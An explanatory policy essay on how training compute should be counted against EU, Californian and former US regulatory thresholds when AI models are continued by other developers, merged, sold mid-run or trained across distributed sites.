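# Counting Training Compute When Models Are Merged, Continued or Passed Between Developers

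## Training compute, legal thresholds and models with several origins

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Engineers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and the largest models take more than 10^25 of them (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, in FLOP per second, would then be the car's speed.

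The European Union and California have rules that apply once training compute passes a fixed amount, called a compute threshold. These rules are simple enough to apply when one company trains a model from start to finish. They are hard to apply when a second company trains a finished model further, when someone averages two models into one, or when a company sells a half-trained model. In these cases, the total compute used to produce the model differs from the compute any one company used, and a regulator has to decide which amount to compare with the threshold.

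### Weights, checkpoints and the stages of training

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. Training sets the weights by repeating a two-step cycle over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model processes a stretch of text and predicts each next token. The training program then measures the error and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to find how each weight should change to reduce it.

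During training, developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, partly as insurance against hardware failure. Anyone who has the file and knows the model's architecture can load it and continue training from that point, even on other machines at another company. Almost every difficulty in this subject arises because a developer pays for the computation once, often spending millions of dollars, and the result is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

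Training usually happens in stages. Pretraining comes first and gives the model its general abilities, using a large amount of broad data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular tasks with a smaller amount of training. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes this later work as far less compute-intensive than pretraining, but that generalisation is less safe now than it was a few years ago. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) point out that newer methods, such as training on data generated by other AI models, have blurred the boundaries between stages. The term "continued training" covers any further training from an existing checkpoint, long or short, by the original developer or a new one. New developers can do this most easily with open-weight models, whose weights anyone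 can download.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Developers estimate the total number of training operations rather than counting them one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the two usual methods.

One works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

For dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token, C ≈ 6PD, where C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass uses roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and the backward pass uses about twice as many operations, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives 6 × 2.5 × 10^9 × 12 × 10^12 = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.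 Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take something like 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens.

The other method works from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reached. The Commission applies this formula to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, or 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds, on chips with a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second. That would be 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed, and about 1.1 × 10^23 at an assumed utilisation of 50%.

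At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the estimate for the same model would be 0.86 × 10^23, which is below the lower of the EU's two thresholds instead of above it. The Commission lets developers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30%, but requires them to document their assumptions.

A company that downloads an open-weight model can get P from the file, but not D or the chip-hours used in training. Unless the original developer has published D or the chip-hours, the new company can only guess how much compute the earlier training used.

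### The thresholds and what they trigger

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. Two training-compute thresholds matter under the Act, and they have different legal standing.

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, is an indicative criterion in the Commission's guidelines and is not in the Act. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute is above 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. But a model that only transcribes speech doesn't count as general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can. The provider of a general-purpose model (the company that puts it on the EU market under its own name) must draw up technical documentation,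 implement a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Some open-source releases are exempt from the documentation duties.

Article 51 of the Act sets the higher threshold, 10^25. Above it, the law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models, and so belongs to the class with "systemic risk". The threshold applies to the "cumulative" amount of computation, which includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as pretraining. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins, so notification can be due before any training has happened. The provider then has heavier duties: evaluating the model, assessing and mitigating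 systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and securing the model against theft or attack. Providers may argue that their model does not belong in the class, but they bear the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the class.

A company that modifies somebody else's model faces a separate threshold, which the Commission normally sets at one third of the original model's training compute.

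The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, with powers that include fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers still supply the compute figure themselves. In November 2026, several civil-society groups wrote to EU leaders that the strictest duties rest on self-declarations and asked for the capacity to check claims about compute, according to Uuk's (2026) summary of the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

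The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act, a measure it adopts itself under powers the Act gives it. Reviewing the threshold was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but by April the Commission had not committed to one, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). No change appears to have followed by early December 2026.

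Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and the current threshold now covers more than 20. Kumar and Manning's forecast leaves out companies that modify existing models, so the rules could cover more models than it predicts.

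California's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained or begun training a model above that threshold, and it counts later fine-tuning together with the original run. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model above the threshold and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The EU threshold applies primarily to models, while California's applies to the developers who trained them, but this difference causes no problems as long as each model has a single developer.

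### Why legislators chose compute

Regulators would ideally assess a model's capabilities, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Developers can estimate compute before training ends, and models trained with more compute are generally more capable. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues add that outsiders, such as the companies that rent out the chips, could in principle verify the compute figure without access to a developer's secrets.

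Training compute is a rough measure of capability, and it is becoming less accurate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would, so a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability each year. Erben and colleagues also note that some recent models owe part of their ability to extra computation when they are used, which a count of training operations leaves out. They still regard compute as the best proxy available before deployment. The law-journal article takes much the same view and would use a threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny.

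### When a model has more than one origin

The reasoning above assumes one developer with one plan and one budget. Three ordinary events break that assumption. The examples below use invented figures, except for the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.

A new party may continue a model's training. Suppose a laboratory uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and publishes the weights. Another company downloads them and uses a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model on scientific papers and computer code. The resulting model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total to train.

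Developers may also merge models by combining the weights of two or more into one, for example by averaging them number by number. Suppose two companies start from the same open checkpoint, which took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each adds 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, one on legal texts and the other on medical texts. A third company then averages the two resulting models, which takes almost no compute compared with training. Adding the two parents' totals gives 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the merged model, but this counts the shared checkpoint twice. Counting it once gives 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

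A developer can also sell a checkpoint in the middle of a training run. Suppose a start-up plans to use 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, runs out of money halfway and sells the model to a competitor, which completes the plan. Each has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If the start-up meant to offer the model in the EU, it should have notified the Commission before it began training, because its planned compute exceeded the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The buyer never planned to exceed the threshold with its own compute. This seems similar to the first case, except that the two developers' training was originally planned as a single run.

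In all three examples, training the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, but no single company used that much. Whether the threshold has any effect depends on which of two counting methods the law adopts. Lineage accounting compares the threshold with the lineage total, which is the compute of all the training jobs whose weights went into the model, counting each job once regardless of who used the compute. Per-actor accounting compares the threshold only with the compute a given developer used itself, so a company working on somebody else's model counts only the compute it added.

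## What counts as one training run

Lineage accounting and per-actor accounting both add up the compute of training jobs, so a regulator who adopts either one still has to know where a model's training begins and ends. The usual unit is the "training run", a term engineers use loosely for whatever stretch of training they are discussing. This does no harm in a laboratory, but it matters for regulation, because the same 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP can be counted as one run above the EU's 10^25 threshold or as two runs below it.

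### Three tests for a run

The most literal definition of a training run is one continuous computing job. Under this job test, a run is everything that one connected set of machines computes from when the training program starts until it stops. If the program stops for any reason or continues elsewhere, any further training counts as a new run.

Under another definition, the descent test, a run includes all the training that led to a model's weights. If each stretch of training is drawn as an arrow from the checkpoint it started with to the checkpoint it produced, the run consists of every arrow on a path to those weights. Each arrow counts once, even if several paths pass through it. Gaps in time and changes of machine or owner make no difference. The compute of a run in this sense is the lineage total.

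A regulator could also define a run by the developer's intention. Under the plan test, a run is all the computation that one developer, or several acting together, performs to carry out one plan to produce a model. A plan is a decision, made before the computing starts, about roughly what to train and how much compute to use. Work that was part of the plan counts even if the developer later discards the resulting weights. Training that the developer thinks of only after finishing the model belongs to a new plan.

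The table applies the tests to five cases. The figures are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10. The last case involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

| Case | Job test | Descent test | Plan test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job crashes at 7.0, restarts from a checkpoint saved at 6.9 and finishes at 12 | 7.0 and 5.1 | 12 | 12.1 |
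| The developer pauses for three months at 6, then adds 6 | 6 and 6 | 12 | 12, or 6 and 6 if it had abandoned the plan |
| The developer moves to another cluster at 8, then adds 4 | 8 and 4 | 12 | 12 |
| After 5 of shared training, three parallel branches use 2 each; the developer averages two and discards one | 5, 2, 2 and 2 | 9 | 11 |
| After 9 of pretraining, the same firm adds 2 of reinforcement learning half a year later | 9 and 2 | 11 | 11 if planned from the start, otherwise 9 and 2 |

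The job test fails when a crash interrupts training. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, according to Erben and colleagues, hardware fails about every 30 minutes. Three months of training would meet more than 4,000 failures, and if each one stopped the program, a training effort of 10^26 FLOP would count as separate runs of about 2 × 10^22 each, too small for any threshold now in force. A legislator could ignore interruptions shorter than, say, a week, but a developer who waited eight days would then have two runs, and there is no technical reason to prefer a week to a day or a quarter. Training a leading model usually takes two to four months, so a three-month pause can last longer than the training it interrupts.

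The job test handles a move to another cluster just as poorly, because the finished model is the same kind of model as if the developer had stayed put. The European Commission's hardware formula allows for such changes. A provider whose number of chips varies applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

A company that rents out chips can see the jobs on its machines, but it normally can't see where the starting weights came from or what the customer intends to do next. So the job test may be useful for spotting large jobs, even though it is a poor way to decide which models a law covers.

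In the crash case, the descent and plan tests give counts that differ only by the 0.1 of work that the crash destroyed, well within the Commission's 30% margin for estimates. The counts differ more for the branches, where one falls below the threshold and the other above it.

For the later reinforcement learning, the descent test gives a clear answer but has no natural stopping point. Suppose the firm adds 2 × 10^23 FLOP every month to its model of 9 × 10^24. The total passes 10^25 in the sixth month, although the firm never started anything engineers would call a large run. The plan test avoids this, but it makes the count depend on what the firm intended. A regulator would need budgets, chip reservations and internal documents to find out, and a firm that expects the question can write those documents accordingly. Such cases are no longer marginal. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate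 that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on training after pretraining, and the 2 units in the example are 18% of the total.

### Copies that train apart and average every few hundred steps

In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips hold the same weights, process different slices of the data, and exchange their corrections before every new step. This needs very fast connections, so it is difficult to do between distant data centres.

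*DiLoCo* (2023), whose title is short for distributed low-communication training, described a way to exchange far less often:

1. Several groups of chips, called workers, each receive a copy of the shared weights. The workers can be in different cities.
2. Each worker trains its own copy on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. In the original method H is several hundred.
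3. Each worker subtracts the weights it started with from the weights it now has, which gives one change per weight.
4. The workers send these changes to one another, and the training program averages them.
5. The program applies the average change to the shared weights, usually with some momentum, meaning that part of the change from earlier rounds carries over.
6. Every worker receives the updated weights, and the next round begins.

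For example, a weight might start a round at 0.50, and four workers training separately might change it by +0.04, 0, +0.08 and +0.04. The average change is +0.04, so, ignoring momentum, all four start the next round with the weight at 0.54. The same happens to billions of weights at once. Because the workers communicate once every H steps instead of at every step, the number of exchanges falls by roughly a factor of H.

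Suppose that each of four workers trains for 100,000 steps, synchronises every 500 steps and uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the averaging at each synchronisation adds almost nothing to it. This is one run under the descent test, because all of the workers' training feeds into the final weights. It is also one run under the plan test, because a single developer set up all four workers to produce one model.

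Under the job test there are at least three possible answers. If the program at each site runs without a break, there are four jobs of 3 × 10^24. If it stops and restarts at each of the 200 synchronisations, there are 800 jobs of 1.5 × 10^22 each. There is one job only if a line that carries traffic every few hundred steps makes the four sites "one connected set of machines". Small engineering choices change the answer. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a version in which workers continue training while the averages are still in transit, so there is no pause between rounds and no reason to count 800 jobs.

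The original paper gives a reason to doubt that one run turns into several at any particular value of H, because DiLoCo becomes an older method at each extreme. If the workers average after every step and use plain gradient descent, the simplest way of updating weights, the result is ordinary training on large batches of data. If they average only once, at the end, it is "souping", a form of merging separately trained models. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that with a larger H the copies drift further apart before averaging, which makes the combined model worse. But this decline in quality is gradual, so it doesn't provide a legal boundary either.

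*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites results in which DiLoCo, with up to eight copies, predicted text as well as ordinary lockstep training did. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 commentary, argues that this kind of training threatens thresholds in general, since a developer can split 10^26 operations across many sites. The objection is sound for the commentary's main example, a rule that requires a data centre to identify any customer who uses enough compute to train a very large model, because a developer could use three or four sites and stay below the limit at each. The objection is much weaker against a rule that counts by descent or by plan, because the number of sites doesn't affect those totals, although a regulator still has to learn that the other sites exist.

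Developers also average checkpoints from different points in one job, because the average often performs better than the last checkpoint alone. For checkpoints saved at 8, 9 and 10 × 10^24 FLOP, adding the three figures gives 2.7 × 10^25, which overcounts because the last checkpoint already includes the training behind the other two. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the increments between checkpoints, which gives 1.0 × 10^25. The descent test gives the same total because it counts each arrow once.

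### The American definitions of 2023 and 2024

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) shows how a compute threshold can go wrong when the training run is left undefined. The order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful models. Until the department set its own technical conditions, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

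The order did not say whether fine-tuning counted towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) point out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that a developer could therefore take a model below the threshold, continue training it on broad, general-purpose data with an additional amount of compute also below the threshold, and end up with a total above it. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 4 × 10^25 later would reach 1.2 × 10^26, but could argue that it had never trained a model above the limit.

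Counting all fine-tuning would have closed the gap, but Pistillo and Villalobos thought this impractical. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either all at once or in total over several rounds. They derived this figure from the 2022 Chinchilla study of how language models improve with scale, in which a model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. They took a 2% fall in error as the smallest reliably detectable improvement. This requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

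The rule would cover the reinforcement learning done half a year later in the table, which adds 22% to the original 9. But the argument for the rule relies on a weak claim, that small amounts of fine-tuning rarely create new general abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on many tasks using 0.1% to 1% of its pretraining compute. Training aimed at particular skills can evidently do much more per FLOP than the Chinchilla curve predicts, so a 15% floor would leave out some changes that a regulator would want to know about.

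The Commerce Department published its own proposal in the Federal Register (2024) that September. It would have required quarterly notices from any US company or person that was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. The proposal defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and gave both pretraining and fine-tuning as examples. The department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its limits for models or computing clusters.

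This settled that fine-tuning is training, but not which operations to add together. If fine-tuning is a process by which a model learns, it could be a run of its own, with its own total to compare with 10^26. A developer that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning might then have conducted two runs below the threshold, or one run of 1.05 × 10^26 above it. The wording fits both readings, and none of the three tests follows from it. The same proposal was much more exact about computing clusters, requiring network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second between the machines. It did not use that figure to separate one training run from another, which was probably wise, because DiLoCo can easily spread a run over slower connections. The department had not made the proposal final when the order behind it was revoked.

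### The EU's model lifecycle

Because the EU threshold covers cumulative compute, the number of runs matters less than what counts as the same model. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines base this on the model's lifecycle, which begins with the large pretraining run, after any smaller experimental runs. Any later development by the same provider, or on its behalf, belongs to the same lifecycle and doesn't create a new model, even if it happens after the model has gone on sale. The Commission acknowledges that techniques such as merging and distillation make it harder to tell where one model ends and another begins, so it interprets "model" broadly. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

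In effect, this rule treats everything developed from one large pretraining run as the same model until another company takes over. Crashes, pauses and changes of cluster don't start a new model. The firm in the table that adds reinforcement learning after half a year still has the same model, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission expects providers below the threshold to monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the lifecycle, so this firm would have to notify the Commission once it knew that the additional training would take the model past 10^25. Training also counts if it produced weights that the provider averages or uses as a starting point, so the total includes the compute used by the workers in a DiLoCo run. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement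 on the guidelines.

Counting compute over a model's whole lifecycle removes most of the incentive to stop and restart training, and it makes a provider assess risks continuously instead of version by version. A lifecycle also has no fixed end, so a provider that keeps updating one set of weights for years has a single model whose compute total can only rise.

Erben and colleagues expected this to become a practical problem. They wrote that the idea of a discrete training run is becoming more ambiguous as developers move towards continuous training, in which compute accumulates without a clear start or finish. They worried mainly about when providers should notify. They propose that providers notify when they commit chips to pretraining, usually between a few days and two weeks before it starts, but a developer that never stops training has no such moment. In that case, they suggest that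 the provider notify when it commits to a training regime that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period, whose length remains open. Providers would still count compute by descent, but their plans would determine when they have to report, which seems reasonable.

### Discarded branches

A developer often trains several variants from the same checkpoint, compares them and keeps the best. The descent test and the plan test disagree most sharply over whether the discarded variants count. Erben and colleagues would leave them out and count only the compute spent on the final run, because they see such branches as experiments that advance the field in general, much as earlier research does.

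Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to the same exclusion in guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. They argue that training several models in different ways and selecting the best is an integral part of making the final model, even though it doesn't use the weights of the rejected models. If a law exempts the rejected models, developers have a reason to shift as much of a project's compute as possible into activities that don't count. Casper and colleagues would therefore count all the compute a developer uses on the project. They accept that the edges of a project are unclear, for instance when basic research leads to a technique that the developer uses in a later model. They propose that developers submit an itemised, auditable report justifying what they left out.

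The Commission's guidelines do not mention discarded branches, and they could support either counting them or leaving them out. A provider may leave out compute that improves a model only through lessons learnt by humans, such as exploratory research or failed experiments with synthetic data. But if a provider generates 100 synthetic training examples and uses the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. When a developer trains three branches to choose among them, the discarded ones look more like the rejected examples than like research. If they count, the case in the table comes to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP rather than 9 × 10^24.

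Counting rejected branches would be harder to enforce. They leave no trace in the released weights, so a regulator would depend on the developer's records, and a developer could describe almost any failed branch as research. It is also unclear how much capability developers can gain through the exemption, because that depends on how much better the best of several branches is than a typical one, which Casper and colleagues do not estimate.

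## Counting everything in a model's ancestry

The European Commission's lifecycle rule defines what counts as part of a model only while the model stays with one provider. Lineage accounting extends the idea across companies by adding up all the training behind the final weights, whoever did it.

### The lineage total

To calculate a lineage total, draw every training job as a point. Then draw an arrow from one job to another wherever the later job started from, or combined, weights that the earlier job produced. (The descent test drew jobs as arrows between checkpoints. This is the same picture with points and arrows swapped, which makes the sum easier to write down.) A model's ancestors are the job that produced it and every job from which a path of arrows leads to that job. The lineage total is then:

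T(m) = Σ c(j), summed over every job j in A(m)

Here m is the job that produced the model, A(m) is the set of its ancestors, including m itself, and c(j) is the compute used in job j alone. Because A(m) is a set, each job counts only once, even if several paths lead from it to m, as happens when merged models share an ancestor.

In practice, a developer would work backwards, listing the last job, then the jobs whose weights it used, then the jobs whose weights those used, and so on, skipping any job already listed. The search ends at jobs that started from random weights.

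Suppose company A pretrains a model, company B trains it further, and company C then does the same. The figures are invented and in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10.

| Job | Ancestors | Compute of the job itself | Lineage total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pretrains | A | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| B continues | A, B | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| C continues | A, B, C | 1.0 | 10.5 |

C's model has a lineage total of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. C crosses the threshold halfway through its job, after using 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and contributes about a tenth of the total. If A went on training its own copy after handing the checkpoint to B, that later work would not count, because it would not have affected the weights C received. A's job would have to be split at the handover.

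A lineage total can't fall as weights pass from one developer to the next, so every descendant of a model above the threshold is also above it. Fine-tuning an open-weight model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a day on one modern chip adds roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a thousandth of one percent, yet the result counts as another model above the threshold. If one model above the threshold had just 1% as many modified versions as the 80,000 that Hugging Face listed for Llama, a pure lineage rule would cover 800 more models, far more than Kumar and Manning forecast in total for the end of 2028. A regulator who counts this way therefore needs another rule to decide which descendants matter.

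### What EU law counts

The EU's rules for cumulative compute, which start with recital 111 of the AI Act, are the closest thing to lineage accounting in current law. A recital is an explanatory passage at the front of an EU law that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. Under recital 111, the cumulative figure includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

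The European Commission builds on this in the annex to its guidelines, which says that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. Under paragraph 121, a developer that creates a model by merging or averaging weights, or by building in existing weights, should include the compute used to train those weights in the cumulative figure. Building in existing weights includes "weight initialisation", which means using them as the starting values for new training, as a company does when it continues training a downloaded checkpoint. The Commission sets no condition on who trained the inherited weights, so C would have to include the 9.5 that A and B used.

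The EU figure is not quite the lineage total because it also includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data, which is not a training job and leaves no weights in the model. Paragraph 121 concerns only the cumulative figure, which matters for the threshold of 10^25. For models without systemic risk, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". It is unclear whether another company's updates to an earlier version of the weights count as updates "in the model", and this could decide whether a small model built on that company's checkpoint exceeds the lower threshold of 10^23.

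The annex also doesn't specify who, if anyone, has to act on the figure. A downstream developer normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if its own training used more than a third of the original's compute. C added 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to a model of 9.5 × 10^24, well short of a third, so it would probably not be a provider, even though its model has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. If C had added 3.5 × 10^24, just over a third, it would be the provider of a model of 1.3 × 10^25 and would have to notify the Commission, even though other companies had done 73% of the training. So the EU counts inherited compute in full, but only for a developer that already qualifies as a provider, which normally depends on how much compute it added itself.

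Sources give different dates for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), so it is unclear which version is in force. The Commission's publication page is dated 18 July 2025. The University of Trento's summary, BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), dates their enactment to November 2025 but lists the same criteria. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two later dates, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but describes the same threshold of 10^23 FLOP and the same open-source exemption. A reissue in 2026 is unconfirmed, so paragraph numbers here follow the July 2025 text. That text refers readers to paragraph 115 for the definition of training compute, which is in paragraph 118, so citations by paragraph number can be wrong.

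### The argument from capability

The argument for lineage accounting has two premises. The first is that training compute predicts what a model can do, and the second is that a model's abilities are in its weights, so they pass to anyone who receives the file. If both are true, the right figure to compare with a threshold is the total compute used to produce the weights, regardless of which companies paid for it.

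If A had done all three jobs itself, with the same data in the same order, the final weights would be the same as C's. Lineage accounting puts the two models in the same legal class. A rule that counts only each developer's own compute puts A's version above the threshold and C's below it, even though the models are identical. A legislator might have good reasons for treating A and C differently, but the model's capabilities can't be one of them.

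The evidence that compute predicts capability comes mostly from scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with compute, data and parameters. The Chinchilla relationship behind the proposed 15% rule for fine-tuning gives a rough estimate of each company's contribution. B raised the total from 7.0 to 9.5, which should reduce the error by about 4.5%, and C raised it from 9.5 to 10.5, which should reduce the error by about 1.5%. C's reduction is below the 2% that Pistillo and Villalobos treated as reliably detectable, so the job that crosses the threshold might make no measurable difference.

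Even those figures probably overstate the gains from B's and C's training. The relationship applies when developers enlarge the model and its training data together. Someone who continues training a finished model normally adds data without changing the model's size, and the gains from adding data alone run out sooner. Ten units of compute spread over three owners may therefore produce a weaker model than ten units used in one well-planned run.

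The error can also go the other way. Pistillo and Villalobos compare three families of fine-tuned models with the models they started from: Bloomz and Flan, which were fine-tuned to follow instructions, and Minerva, which was fine-tuned on mathematics. In every case the fine-tuning used less than 10% as much compute as the original training. From this comparison, they conclude that fine-tuning can have a significant effect on capabilities, particularly in narrow tasks. On the Chinchilla curve, 10% more compute would lower prediction error by only about 1.4%. Test scores and prediction error are different measures, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a FLOP of fine-tuning and a FLOP of pretraining have different effects.

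This has become more important as developers have moved more computation to later stages, as DeepSeek did with R1. If C's 1.0 were reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason through hard problems, it might matter more than B's 2.5 of training on additional web text, but the lineage total would be 10.5 either way.

One could try to correct for this by multiplying each job's compute by a factor for how much capability it adds. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a similar correction for model expansion, in which a developer uses the weights of a small model to start training a larger one. They recommend that regulators allow for a compute saving of 20% to 76%. Under that range, an expanded model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP could be as capable as one trained from scratch with anything from 7.5 × 10^24 to 2.5 × 10^25. The EU threshold falls inside those bounds, so the correction can't settle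 whether the model should count as above it. They say more research could produce better estimates, since the current ones come from experiments that were not designed to measure the savings. Until then, an unadjusted sum has the advantage that two people with the same records will get the same number.

The premise that capability is in the weights is stronger. Two companies that run the same file with the same software and settings have the same model, whoever trained it. But the lineage total counts training whose effects the weights may have lost. Continued training on narrow data can make a neural network worse at things it learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If C trained the model so heavily on chemical formulas that it could no longer write a coherent letter, the model's lineage total would still go up.

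Partial inheritance is harder to handle. Suppose a developer takes the component that reads images out of a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and attaches it to a small language model that took 10^23. The component contains 2% of the large model's parameters. The lineage formula counts whole jobs, so the small model inherits all 3 × 10^25 and is far above the threshold. A proportional rule would give it 2% of that, or 6 × 10^23, but abilities are not spread evenly over parameters, and there is no reason to think 2% is right either. The Commission's wording, which refers to the compute used to train "the combined model weights", might support the smaller figure if the parts had been trained separately, but it doesn't help where a developer trained them all together.

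Some of a model's capability also comes from the compute it uses to answer questions, rather than from its weights. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of this compute usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100. This is a problem for every training-compute threshold, so it is not a reason to count only part of a model's lineage.

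The lineage total is too high for models that have lost what they inherited, and too low for models whose last training stages were unusually productive. The AI Act allows for both errors, since providers can contest the classification and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Lineage accounting seems to me a defensible way to decide which models a regulator should look at, but a much weaker measure of how dangerous they are.

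### When the smallest contributor crosses the threshold

Critics of this way of counting can object that C would have all the systemic-risk duties, including protecting the weights against theft, even though it did less than a tenth of the training and its share may have made no detectable difference to the model. If A and B published their checkpoints, anyone could download the result of 9.5 units of training, and C would be protecting only the 1.0 units it added.

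The burden also depends on the order of the work. If C had trained the model before B, C's model would have stood at 8.0 and B would have crossed the threshold instead, even though the three jobs and the total were the same. If a checkpoint is already at 9.9, any company that adds more than 10^23 FLOP crosses the threshold. Developers would therefore have a reason to build on a model with less compute in its history, even if one with more were safer or better documented.

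Defenders of lineage accounting can answer that every threshold has this feature. When a single company trains a model to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, the last tenth of the compute triggers all the duties, and nobody finds this odd because the duties concern the whole model. C is also offering the whole model, and only C can test it, since A and B have never seen the final weights.

The law could also make C's duties smaller. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says downstream developers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Those that do must document only their modification and the new training data, not the entire model. For C that would mean describing its own 1.0. But this relief applies to the lighter duties, which are the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training content. The Commission expects a company that substantially modifies a systemic-risk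 model to comply with the systemic-risk duties as well, and mentions no such limit on them. Those duties are the expensive ones, and they apply when a model crosses 10^25.

The Commission's reason is that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. This is fair when the modification is large, but it is much less convincing for C, because A and B could probably have predicted C's model quite well.

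C could also contest the classification. The European Commission will consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold, along with benchmark scores and other evidence, when judging whether it is among the most advanced. C would have a better case if its model were 5% over the threshold than if it were at three times the threshold, particularly as the standard for "most advanced" rises over time. C could not rely on having added good safeguards, because the Commission does not accept mitigations as a reason to leave the systemic-risk class. The duties continue during the dispute, so a small company would have to pay for both compliance and the dispute.

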